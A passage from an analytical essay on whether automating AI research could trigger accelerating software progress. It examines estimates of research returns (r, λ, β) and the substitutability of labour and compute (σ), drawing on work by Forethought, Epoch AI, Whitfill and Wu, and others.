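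The same ambiguity exists when r is below 1, but in that case smaller parameters make progress faster. In Forethought's example with r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, which corresponds to λ = 1. If λ and β were half as large, each doubling would take only 16% longer than the last, and the first five doublings would take about seven months instead of ten (own calculation).

These times also depend slightly on whether one fixes the first doubling time or the initial growth rate. The table fixes the first doubling at 4.5 months, but past data measure a growth rate. If progress starts at that rate and accelerates, the first doubling takes a little less than 4.5 months. The four times are then 30, 21, 15 and 7.5 months, and doubling both parameters exactly halves the time (own calculation).

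### Assumptions behind the calculation

The calculation starts when AI does all the research, but assumes that progress is then no faster than today. Full automation could greatly increase research effort. In the law of motion, a sudden tenfold increase in effort multiplies the growth rate by 10^λ, which is 5 if λ is 0.7, 25 if it is 1.4 and 630 if it is 2.8 (own calculation). Where the parameters lie along the flat direction therefore affects the size of the initial jump as well as the acceleration that follows. If humans still had to do some of the research, effort would not necessarily rise in proportion to efficiency, and the acceleration could be weaker or absent.

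Another assumption is that λ and β stay constant while effort grows several hundredfold. Economists have mostly checked the law of motion against growth of a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that this law puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so under it a large enough workforce could produce any amount of progress immediately. But researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. After a tenfold speed-up, efficiency would double every two weeks, but Chan and colleagues note that a single training run can take three months or more. Companies might avoid this delay by improving the same model repeatedly instead of training new ones, though nobody knows how much improvement that allows.

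The equation also breaks down eventually. With Chan and colleagues' parameters, the growth rate reaches ten times its initial value after 17.1 months and a hundred times after 18.8, then becomes infinite at 19 (own calculation). The 17-month figure therefore describes an acceleration about two months before the model must fail.

For simplicity, Chan and colleagues also leave out shortages of computing power and data, which could prevent acceleration even if r is above 1.

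### How uneven growth separates λ from β

Changes in the growth of research effort could determine λ and β separately. If effort suddenly doubles and then continues to grow at its old rate, the growth rate of efficiency immediately rises by a factor of 2^λ. As efficiency climbs, ideas get harder to find, and the growth rate falls back to its old level, more quickly if β is large. Efficiency ends up 2^r times as high as it would otherwise have been. That final gain depends only on r, so separating λ from β requires data from the transition.

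Two published sets of parameters for the whole economy illustrate this. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb assumed a λ of 1 and estimated β at about 3.1, according to Erdil and colleagues. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of ¾ and a β of 2.4. The ratio λ/β is almost the same in both, at 0.32 and 0.31. A sudden tenfold increase in the number of researchers would initially speed up technological progress tenfold with the first pair and 5.6-fold with the second, but with either pair it would eventually leave technology about twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been (own calculation).

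A change in how fast effort grows has a delayed effect of the same kind. If AI efficiency has been doubling every 4.5 months under balanced growth and companies then halve the growth rate of their research effort, efficiency will eventually double only every nine months, whatever λ and β are. A year after the change, though, efficiency would be doubling every 7.2 months with Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β, every 6.2 months with both values halved, and every 8.3 months with both doubled (own calculation). Measuring the doubling time to within a few weeks would be enough to tell these cases apart. Published estimates currently range from under four months to more than seven, partly because they count different kinds of improvement.

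The more closely effort and efficiency have moved together, the less well a real record can separate the two parameters. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb: if the logarithms of the two series have a correlation of ρ, n observations separate the parameters about as well as n(1 − ρ²) uncorrelated ones. In the US productivity data, the correlation is 0.974, so 67 years of data are equivalent to about three uncorrelated observations. At that correlation, matching 30 uncorrelated observations would take almost 600 years of annual data (own calculation from the rule of thumb). From the US data, Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and β at 5.42 (standard error 2.51). They could estimate r much more precisely, at 0.25 (standard error 0.06), provided that λ is positive.

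Computer chess has a much more uneven record. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Because testing rose and fell while the program improved, and they had 255 measurements of its efficiency, they could estimate λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, both with standard errors below 0.1.

The same unevenness makes the balanced-growth formula unreliable. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the formula gives an r of 2.4, but the full model gives 0.83. The fitted parameters imply that the growth rate was falling by more than a tenth each year (own calculation), which makes the formula's answer too high. The full model can also mislead, because developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas. Some of the progress would then be due to the ideas rather than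 the testing, and Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this.

No comparable series exists for AI research. The law of motion has three unknown constants, λ, β and c, but Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate of efficiency for each area they studied. They used Erdil and colleagues' method, which starts from a broad prior and updates it with that one number. When Erdil and colleagues applied it to computer vision, the 90% intervals were 0.29 to 6.0 for λ and 0.22 to 4.1 for β, so the top of each was around 20 times the bottom. The interval for r was much narrower, from 0.82 to 2.4.

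The prior largely determines even the wide interval for β. Keeping Erdil and colleagues' prior for λ and β but fixing r at their central estimate of 1.44 gives an interval for β of 0.19 to 3.7, almost the same as the published one (own calculation). Chan and colleagues' values of 1.40 and 1.01 come from the same kind of analysis. The data had some influence on the ratio of these two values, but their sizes, and therefore the 17 months, depend heavily on the prior.

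Growth may be getting less steady. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 report by OpenAI that the share of its research compute spent on running AI models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A break like this could separate λ from β if outsiders knew how much it added to research effort. Because the share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, but it could now be anything from a tiny fraction of OpenAI's research compute to nearly all of it. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring the returns to research outside balanced growth as work still to be done.

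## How wide is the range of returns to AI research?

Published estimates of r for software run from about 0.8 to 4. Most of the central values are above 1, the threshold for acceleration once AI does all the research. But most of these estimates count researchers but not the growing computing power they used. Correcting for the missing compute moves most of the range below 1.

### Estimates from counts of authors

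Erdil and colleagues produced many of the figures that later work uses. Besides US productivity and computer chess, they studied four areas of software. Two are in AI: computer vision, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The other two are SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming, which finds the best plan within given limits. They had a single figure for progress in each area. For example, the training efficiency of vision systems doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. To measure research labour, they counted how many different people had published papers on each subject, using OpenAlex, a database of academic work.

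In 2025 Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The table shows their 90% intervals, as Chan and colleagues report them, alongside the earlier results.

| Field | Erdil and colleagues, central value | Erdil and colleagues, 90% interval | Ho and Whitfill, 90% interval |
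|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | – | – | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | – |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | – |

Among the AI fields, only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1, and only just. For the other two, vision and reinforcement learning, simply dividing the growth rates gives 1.45 and 1.66, close to the central values. The statistical method mainly adds an allowance for noise. Its prior puts r between about 0.03 and 37 with 90% probability, so even one growth rate narrows the range a great deal.

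The intervals also assume that author counts track research effort. In computer vision, the published figures imply that author numbers grew by about 89% a year. If the effort that drove progress grew by only 30% a year, simple division would give an r of 3.5, and if it grew by 150%, r would be 1.0 (own calculation). Author counts can easily mismeasure this growth. Erdil and colleagues counted only vision papers that also concerned deep learning, and they warn that narrow counts grow especially fast in new fields, which start from a small base.

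The figure for SAT solvers has an even weaker basis. One paper's abstract stated that better algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this with the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware to get a two-year doubling time for the algorithms.

The agreement among the estimates for the AI fields is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all use the same method, prior and way of counting labour. A mistake in any of these would affect every row of the table.

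Computer chess has much better data, so Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary from the research group where Erdil and colleagues worked, gives it more weight than the other fields. The estimated r for chess is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 90% interval of roughly 0.58 to 1.07 (own calculation). But chess engines differ from language models. The result is not an estimate for labour alone either, because the number of tests run each day depends on computers as well as developers.

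### Forethought's adjustments

Forethought started from these figures in March 2025 and adjusted them by judgement. It added an estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, which it got by dividing a median improvement of 28% a year by the roughly 7% yearly growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees. For comparison, it cited earlier estimates of about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for AI chips, though it thought these might be somewhat too high.

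Forethought then considered progress that measures of training efficiency leave out. Developers also improve a model after its main training, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it tools. These gains multiply those from better training. Forethought estimated that counting them might as much as double r, and that counting new capabilities might double it again. Its best guess was an r of about 1 to 4.

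This range describes a period when computing power was growing quickly. Forethought lowered it to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips. Most of the field estimates come from Erdil and colleagues, and the adjustments are educated guesses, so neither range is an independent measurement. Of these adjustments, the halving for fixed chips matters most because it moves the bottom of the range from the threshold to well below it.

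### A range from growth rates

Growth rates for AI companies provide a more direct estimate of r. Under balanced growth, r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If growth is given as a yearly multiple, the rate is the natural logarithm of that multiple, so tripling each year is a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10.

Cunningham and colleagues collected published estimates of both. Three of the efficiency figures cover pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that pretraining efficiency triples each year. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that it grows 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. Two other estimates cover the whole process of building a model, including the later stages of training. Whitfill and colleagues put that growth at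 3.5-fold a year in 2025, and Ho put it at tenfold in 2026.

For research inputs, the estimates run from twofold to threefold a year for staff at frontier companies and reach 3.3-fold for AI chips. The staff figures include people who do no research, and the chip figure covers all AI chips, not only those that researchers use. Combining the extremes gives:

lowest r = ln 1.5 / ln 3.3 = 0.34, and highest r = ln 10 / ln 2 = 3.3

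This is an outer bound because it combines mismatched figures. The low end divides progress on small models by the growth of chips alone, as if researchers contributed nothing. It also leaves out most of what companies get for research spending, including better large models and better post-training. Without the small-model figure, the lowest value would be 0.77 (own calculation). The high end divides progress across the whole process by the lowest estimate of staff growth and ignores computing power, which grew faster.

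The range also leaves out the error in each estimate. Forethought cites an analysis of language models in which training efficiency doubled every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. This means efficiency grew between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. If research effort grew threefold a year, this uncertainty alone would put r between 0.54 and 1.5 (own calculation).

### How much of the credit belongs to compute

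Suppose that a company's staff, computing power and algorithmic efficiency all double every year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff gives 1, which suggests that doubling the staff alone would eventually double efficiency. But this ignores the contribution of computing power, which also doubled. If labour has a weight of 41% in research effort, doubling the staff alone multiplies effort by 2^0.41, or 1.33, so efficiency would eventually rise by only a third (own calculation).

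Let γ be the weight of compute in research effort, as before, so labour's weight is 1 − γ. If σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1, these weights stay constant and the growth of effort is:

g_R = (1−γ)·g_L + γ·g_K

Here g_L and g_K are the growth rates of labour and compute. An analyst who divides by labour growth alone gets:

g_A/g_L = r × [(1−γ) + γ·g_K/g_L]

If labour and compute grow at the same rate, the bracket equals 1 and the result is r for both inputs together. But with a fixed stock of chips, only labour can grow, so acceleration depends on (1−γ)·r. If compute grows faster than labour, the bracket exceeds 1 and the analyst overstates labour's contribution even more.

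When labour and compute grow in step, their contributions can't be separated using records of progress, so economists estimate them from spending. Ho and Whitfill cite a 2024 budget in which OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute. Adding 1% to each would cost $7 million and $10 million respectively. If OpenAI chose the cheapest mix for its research, the extra compute must add ten sevenths as much to research effort as the extra staff. Otherwise, the company could have done better by moving money from one to the other. Each input's weight then equals its share of spending, which gives labour 41%. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if companies choose badly, the shares reflect only what the companies believed about the value of each input.

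Multiplying the outer bound by labour's 41% share gives a range of about 0.14 to 1.4 for labour alone. But that share is uncertain. When Ho and Whitfill counted only research staff, included stock-based pay and used a broader measure of research spending, compute's share rose from 59% to about 75%. Labour's share would then be about 25%, and the range would fall to 0.08 to 0.83. The top of the labour-only range is above 1 only if labour's share is more than 30% (own calculation).

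Using one set of growth rates for staff and compute throughout narrows the range. The table assumes twofold to threefold growth in staff, 3.3-fold growth in compute, and a labour share of 41% (own calculation from Cunningham and colleagues' figures and OpenAI's budget).

| Measure of algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth | r for labour and compute together | r for labour alone |
|---|---|---|---|
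| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.35 to 0.41 | 0.14 to 0.17 |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 0.79 to 0.93 | 0.33 to 0.38 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 0.95 to 1.11 | 0.39 to 0.46 |
| Whole process, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.08 to 1.27 | 0.45 to 0.52 |
| Whole process, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 1.99 to 2.33 | 0.82 to 0.96 |

The value of 1.4 disappears because it requires compute to have grown only twofold a year. Every value for labour alone is now below 1, but modest changes to the inputs would raise the highest above 1. For example, it would be 1.15 if research compute had grown only 2.5-fold a year (own calculation).

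Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 show how much leaving out compute can change the estimate. Staff grew 2.3-fold a year, spending on compute 3.7-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth alone gives returns of 1.29. Including compute, with a weight of 0.67, gives 0.96 for both inputs together and 0.32 for labour alone, about a quarter of the first estimate (own calculation).

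The estimates based on author counts have the same problem. Ho and Whitfill note that giving compute a weight of two thirds would divide them all by three and put every central value below 1. For language models, the central value would fall from 1.9 to about 0.6, although the top of the 90% interval would still be 1.07. Forethought's adjustment for fixed hardware was smaller, a factor of two.

All these corrections depend on σ being 1. As AI researchers multiplied and the number of chips stayed the same, labour's weight would shrink if σ were lower and grow if it were higher. The corrections are too large if better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, since the same chips could then run more experiments.

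Labour's share also need not stay at its 2024 level. When a company pays for compute to run AI systems that do research, it is buying research labour, even though the bill is for compute. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend this way. If this spending has become large, the share spent on salaries understates labour's total share.

### Errors in measuring research effort

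Even if an analyst includes compute, the figures for research effort will contain errors. In 1934 the economist Ragnar Frisch showed how to bound the slope of a line when both variables contain random errors. An analyst could plot 20 steadily growing companies, with the growth rate of each company's research effort on the horizontal axis and the growth rate of its algorithmic efficiency on the vertical axis. With perfect data and the same r for every company, the points would lie on a line with slope r.

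Errors in research effort spread the points sideways, so an ordinary regression of efficiency on effort gives a line that is too flat. The analyst can also regress effort on efficiency and then turn the equation round to get a slope on the original graph. Errors in efficiency make this second line too steep. The true slope lies between the two:

cov(x, y)/var(x) ≤ r ≤ var(y)/cov(x, y)

Here x is the measured growth of effort, y is the measured growth of efficiency, var is the variance and cov is the covariance, which measures how much x and y vary together. Suppose the variance of x is 0.04, the variance of y is 0.09 and the covariance is 0.036. Then r lies between the two slopes, 0.9 and 2.5 (own calculation). It is 0.9 if all the error is in efficiency and 2.5 if all the error is in effort. The variances and the covariance do not show how much of the error is in each.

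The lower bound divided by the upper bound equals the square of the correlation between x and y, so a stronger correlation gives a narrower range. In this example the correlation is 0.6, so the lower bound (0.9) is 36% of the upper bound (2.5). With a correlation of 0.95, it would be about 90%.

The result requires errors that are unrelated to each other and to the true values. Random mistakes in headcounts might meet this condition, but errors from using the wrong measure of effort do not. If staff numbers always grow 1.5 times as fast as true research effort, the points still lie on a perfect line and both regressions give the same slope, but that slope is only two thirds of r. In the US productivity data, the logarithms of productivity and researcher numbers have a correlation of 0.974, so Frisch's bounds on the slope between them would be only about 5% apart (own calculation), even though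 the same data cannot rule out that researchers had no effect on productivity. Any two series that rise steadily will be highly correlated, whether or not one measures what drives the other.

Frisch's bounds cannot yet improve the estimates for AI. Each field studied has one average growth rate, and a regression cannot fit a slope to a single point. Chess has many observations, but its growth was too uneven for the slope to equal r. Figures for many AI companies would help, but Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside companies among the biggest unknowns. Companies also learn from each other's research, so one with a small staff might improve almost as fast as its larger rivals. Both regression slopes would then be lower than r for the industry as a whole.

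### Which way the other biases push

Rapid growth in compute can push estimates of r up even when the analyst counts compute as a research input. As Chan and colleagues point out, some algorithms save much more computation in large training runs than in small ones, so r could be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

Estimates of r can be too low or too high depending on whose work is counted. Ho and Whitfill think that staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. Since companies use academic ideas, figures for companies alone would then overstate the growth of the research behind their progress, which makes r too low. Headcounts that include sales and support staff also make r too low if those departments grew faster than research, and too high if they grew more slowly.

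Estimates based only on pretraining are probably too low, because they leave out later improvements to the same models. Forethought cites an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often matched the gain from a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally a hundredfold increase, on particular tasks. But even a large one-off gain raises r only to the extent that it raises the average growth rate. The jump from 3.5-fold to tenfold between the two whole-process estimates could reflect faster progress, a difference in method, or both.

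New capabilities are harder to count. If smarter AI systems add more to research effort than their efficiency suggests, the r that matters for acceleration is higher. But Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, so measuring progress by intelligence could lower r instead.

The most important gap may be between the costs of training and running AI systems. The size of an automated workforce depends directly on running costs, but the estimates of r for AI use training efficiency (or, for reinforcement learning, how much practice a system needs). Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the level.

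With the input growth rates in the table and labour's share at 41%, r for labour alone exceeds 1 if efficiency grows more than about 11-fold a year, or 17-fold if staff numbers tripled (own calculation). Some of the price declines are faster than these thresholds and some are slower. They also reflect cheaper hardware and, as Forethought notes of similar figures, changes in profit margins, so they overstate the growth of software efficiency by an unknown amount. If software accounted for most of the faster declines, r for labour alone could be well above 1. The slowest declines would leave it below 1 even if software accounted for all of them.

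## Can the data show whether a shortage of computing power would stop the feedback loop?

Automated researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas. All the corrections for compute described above assumed that σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, is exactly 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits total research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Existing data do not show whether σ is above or below 1, and much longer records of the same kind might not either.

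### The ceiling on research effort

The ceiling follows from Whitfill and Wu's constant-elasticity formula for research effort:

R = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

It is easiest to measure each input in units of today's amount, so that K, L and R all start at 1. The weights are then the spending shares from OpenAI's 2024 budget, 59% for compute (γ) and 41% for labour (1 − γ).

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With K still at 1, only the compute term remains:

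highest possible R = γ^(1/ρ) = (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ))

With γ at 59%, 1/γ is 1.7, and the ceiling is 1.7 raised to the power σ/(1−σ). When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the ceiling is 1.7. When σ is 0.7, the exponent is 7/3 and the ceiling is 3.4. When σ is 0.9, the exponent is 9 and the ceiling is about 120. The table shows how quickly research effort approaches these ceilings (own calculation from the formula and OpenAI's budget).

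| Labour, as a multiple of today's | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 9.4 | 17 |
| 1 million | 1.7 | 3.4 | 33 | 300 |
| Unlimited | 1.7 | 3.4 | 120 | No ceiling |

The difference between a σ of 0.9 and a σ of 1 hardly matters with ten times the labour, but it changes effort by a factor of nine with a million times the labour. Records from companies whose mix of labour and compute has changed only modestly therefore provide little evidence about what would happen after full automation.

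Progress stops accelerating well before effort reaches the ceiling. Acceleration requires r multiplied by labour's share to exceed 1, and when σ is below 1, that share falls as labour grows. If r for labour and compute together is 3, somewhat above the 2.33 at the top of the narrower range from growth rates, labour's share has to stay above a third. Starting from 41%, it drops to a third once labour has grown 2.2-fold if σ is 0.7, or 21-fold if σ is 0.9 (own calculation). A company that replaced thousands of people with millions of AI researchers would pass either point immediately, so its research would jump to a higher speed and then slow down.

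### Why records of inputs and prices do not reveal σ

If labour and compute always grow by the same factor x, the formula gives R = x for every value of σ, so such data fit every value equally well. Economists can learn about σ only from periods in which the ratio of compute to labour changed.

Companies usually change their mix of compute and labour because relative prices change. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily substitute compute for labour will buy much more compute, while one that can't will change its mix only slightly. Suppose the price of compute falls to a quarter of its old level relative to wages, and compute per researcher rises eightfold. If nothing else has changed, σ is log 8 divided by log 4, or 1.5.

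Usually something else has changed. Better programming tools let each researcher do more, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. Let b be the productivity of a unit of compute relative to that of a researcher, w the wage and p the price of compute. A company that minimises its costs will choose:

log(K/L) = σ·log(w/p) + (σ−1)·log b + constant

In the example, a σ of 2 fits the data if b has halved, but a σ of 0.5 fits just as well if b has fallen to a sixteenth of its starting value, meaning that researchers became 16 times as productive relative to compute (own calculation). Nobody observes b directly, so the analyst can choose almost any σ and find a history of b that fits the data. Data on total output do not help, because the analyst can fit them by assuming that both inputs became more or less productive together.

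Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved in 1978 that time series of output, inputs and prices cannot separate σ from technical change that favours one input, unless the analyst restricts the form of that change. In the terms used earlier, σ and the history of b form a flat direction.

Economists often assume that b changes at a steady rate and add a time trend to the regression. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, report that studies of the wider economy that do this typically find a σ below 1, but they object that the trend "simply assumes" the problem away. Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, are more optimistic. They generated artificial data with a known σ and found conditions under which their methods could recover it. But *Are factor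 biases and substitution identifiable?* applied a method of this type to Canadian data, which measure the inputs more consistently than the US and European data in earlier work, and still could not determine σ well.

The alternative is to find price changes unrelated to technology. An experiment would give even cleaner evidence, and Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets.

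### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu studied how four companies responded as compute became far cheaper relative to the wages of AI researchers between 2014 and 2024. Their data cover DeepMind for the whole period, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023.

They acknowledge that much of the data is guesswork. They took wages for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI up to 2018 from financial statements, and filled in the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Their headcounts include staff who do no research. They priced compute at the rental rates of the chips that each company was probably using. They had no figures for research compute, so they divided estimates of each company's training compute by three. The news site The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every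 year.

They then fitted two models. The compute model uses the formula above, with labour and compute as the inputs and no change in b. It gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. The estimate is high because compute per employee rose by more than the relative price of compute fell. If σ were below 1, companies would have spent a smaller share of their budgets on compute as it became cheaper, but they spent a larger share.

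The frontier-experiments model replaces compute with the number of experiments that a company can run near the scale of its largest models:

E = x·K/T

Here T is the compute used to train frontier models, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale is informative enough, x is 1,000. The value of x does not affect σ as long as it stays constant. Under this model, a unit of compute loses value as frontier models grow, because it covers a smaller part of a useful experiment. Training runs grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computation became cheaper. Companies kept paying, which suggests that their researchers could not do without the experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. A negative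 σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The models differ in whether they assume that a useful experiment has to grow along with the frontier model. In the equation for log(K/L), b is constant in the compute model and falls in proportion to T in the frontier-experiments model. The gap between 2.58 and −0.10 is therefore an example of the problem that Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez described.

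Whitfill and Wu find the same pattern when they use only DeepMind, which has the best wage data (σ estimates of 2.30 and −0.01), and when they isolate the price changes that come from local wages for skilled workers (2.77 and 0.13). With data only from 2020 onwards, however, the compute model's estimate is 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.67, which is too imprecise to rule out a σ below 1.

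Estimating research compute as a third of training compute is a particular problem for the frontier-experiments model. It makes the number of frontier experiments constant by construction, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot. Because the regression already controls for training compute, only headcount is left to explain. A σ near zero then means that companies with a given amount of training compute did not employ fewer people when wages rose relative to the price of compute (own derivation from Whitfill and Wu's equation). Fast-growing companies might have kept hiring for reasons that have little to do with experiments.

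The ratio of experiment compute to training compute is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments, which is nine to one instead of one to three. Some of the difference may come from what each source counts as training. An error that stayed the same over time would not matter, but nobody has published how the ratio changed over the decade.

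### Objections from readers

After Whitfill and Wu posted an earlier version of the paper online, one reader objected that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu agreed that their compute model was wrong under this assumption, because it understated how much the price of useful compute had fallen. They re-estimated the model with efficiency doubling every eight months and got a σ of 0.89.

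The published paper includes this result among its robustness checks and describes the estimates as "qualitatively similar", although a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling and a σ of 2.58 does not. With a standard error of 0.12, the new estimate is also compatible with a σ slightly above 1.

The reader's assumption also makes σ much less important. If efficiency gains double both AI labour and experiments, they double research effort whatever σ is, and the condition for acceleration is again λ > β. The relevant figure is then r for labour and compute together (0.35 to 2.33, based on the growth rates above) instead of r for labour alone (0.14 to 0.96). This holds only if both inputs become more efficient at the same rate. If experiments improve more slowly and σ is below 1, they will slow the growth of research effort.

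The frontier-experiments model is less exposed to this objection. Better algorithms make the compute used for experiments more productive, but they do the same for frontier training, and to the same degree, so the number of experiments at the frontier stays the same. One acknowledged exception is that a company could stop making its frontier model more capable for a while and train models of the same capability with less and less compute.

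Another reader calculated that the training figures implied OpenAI spent about $30 million on research compute over 2023 and 2024, although it spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. The authors replied that an undercount does not bias σ if it is unrelated to relative prices, but that the mismatch should make people less confident in the results. A third reader doubted that AI companies choose the cheapest mix, because they may be unable to hire as fast as they would like and large buyers of chips get discounts. The authors accepted that either could bias σ.

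### Which values of σ the estimates exclude

Extending each of the two main estimates of σ by 1.96 times the larger of its standard errors gives a range of 1.3 to 3.9 for the compute model and 0 to 0.72 for the frontier-experiments model (own calculation). The two values of σ can be compared for a takeoff on fixed hardware, because the number of experiments is proportional to compute if frontier training runs stop growing.

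If one of the models is right, σ is therefore not between 0.72 and 1.3. This rules out 1, the value used in the earlier corrections for compute, but leaves two very different outcomes possible.

- Under the frontier-experiments model, unlimited labour raises research effort at most 3.9-fold. Progress cannot keep accelerating unless ideas get easier to find.
- Under the compute model, there is no ceiling, and labour's share of research effort rises as AI researchers multiply. If r is 1.2, growth in labour starts to accelerate progress once there is about 25 times as much of it as today (own calculation). Millions of AI researchers would be well past that point.

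The gap around σ = 1 disappears if we consider more than the two models. The version in which experiments need less compute gives a range of 0.65 to 1.13, and the compute model fitted to data since 2020 gives 0.2 to 2.8. Together, the estimates exclude only values above about 3.9 (own calculation), and acceleration does not depend on how far σ is above 1.

### Evidence from outside AI companies

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues for a low σ. Among the software fields Epoch AI has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. That suggests compute matters, but Epoch AI notes that it does not show whether labour could replace compute, so it uses evidence from other industries. A 2014 study by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval put the elasticity of substitution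 between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. With that value, Epoch AI expects a software-only acceleration to fade before efficiency has risen tenfold.

The essay does not show the calculation, but the formula supports its conclusion. If σ is 0.7, labour's initial share is 41% and experiments do not come to need less compute, acceleration ends before a tenfold gain for any r below about 4.8 (own calculation). Every value in the range estimated from growth rates is below that. The conclusion therefore depends little on r and almost entirely on whether 0.7 is the right σ for AI research.

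Epoch AI also points out that researchers have been automating parts of their work for decades, with software libraries, laboratory equipment and lately language models, without a dramatic acceleration. This argument predates most of the automation at AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems' share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Epoch AI calls the evidence low-quality and does not rule out a σ of 1 or more for AI research.

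Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a reply to Epoch AI, that estimates from other industries are a weak guide. They typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be about six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

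Studies that follow industries for longer also tend to find a higher σ. Charles Jones has suggested that this is because producers eventually invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could make this adjustment in days or weeks. However, some of the new methods would need testing, which takes compute.

Davidson's most direct argument is that low values of σ imply too low a limit on the speed of AI progress. The economic estimates he considers correspond to a σ between about 0.45 and 0.87. With equal weights on labour and compute, that range would limit progress to between two and 100 times its current speed. He considers a limit below ten times implausible because abundant researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, run smaller ones and optimise every part of the software, all with the same chips. He concludes that σ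 is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

The inferred σ depends on the weight given to compute. A ceiling of at least ten requires a σ above 0.77 with equal weights, 0.81 if compute's weight is 59%, and 0.89 if it is 75% (own calculation). The inferred σ also depends on a judgement about how fast research could go, which no company has tested. With the same formula, a lower guess for the maximum speed gives a lower σ.

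Davidson also makes a historical argument against the frontier-experiments model. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer experiments near the frontier than before. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it did not. This counts against a σ near zero, though individual companies may have kept up their own experiments by spending more.

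People who train large models often report that results change with scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes work by a University of Chicago team that reviewed past advances and ran some small tests. The team found that the largest advances have historically needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and that more research might improve those predictions. Better predictions would raise x in the frontier-experiments model, which would increase the number of useful experiments without any new chips.

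### Algorithms that pay off at large scale

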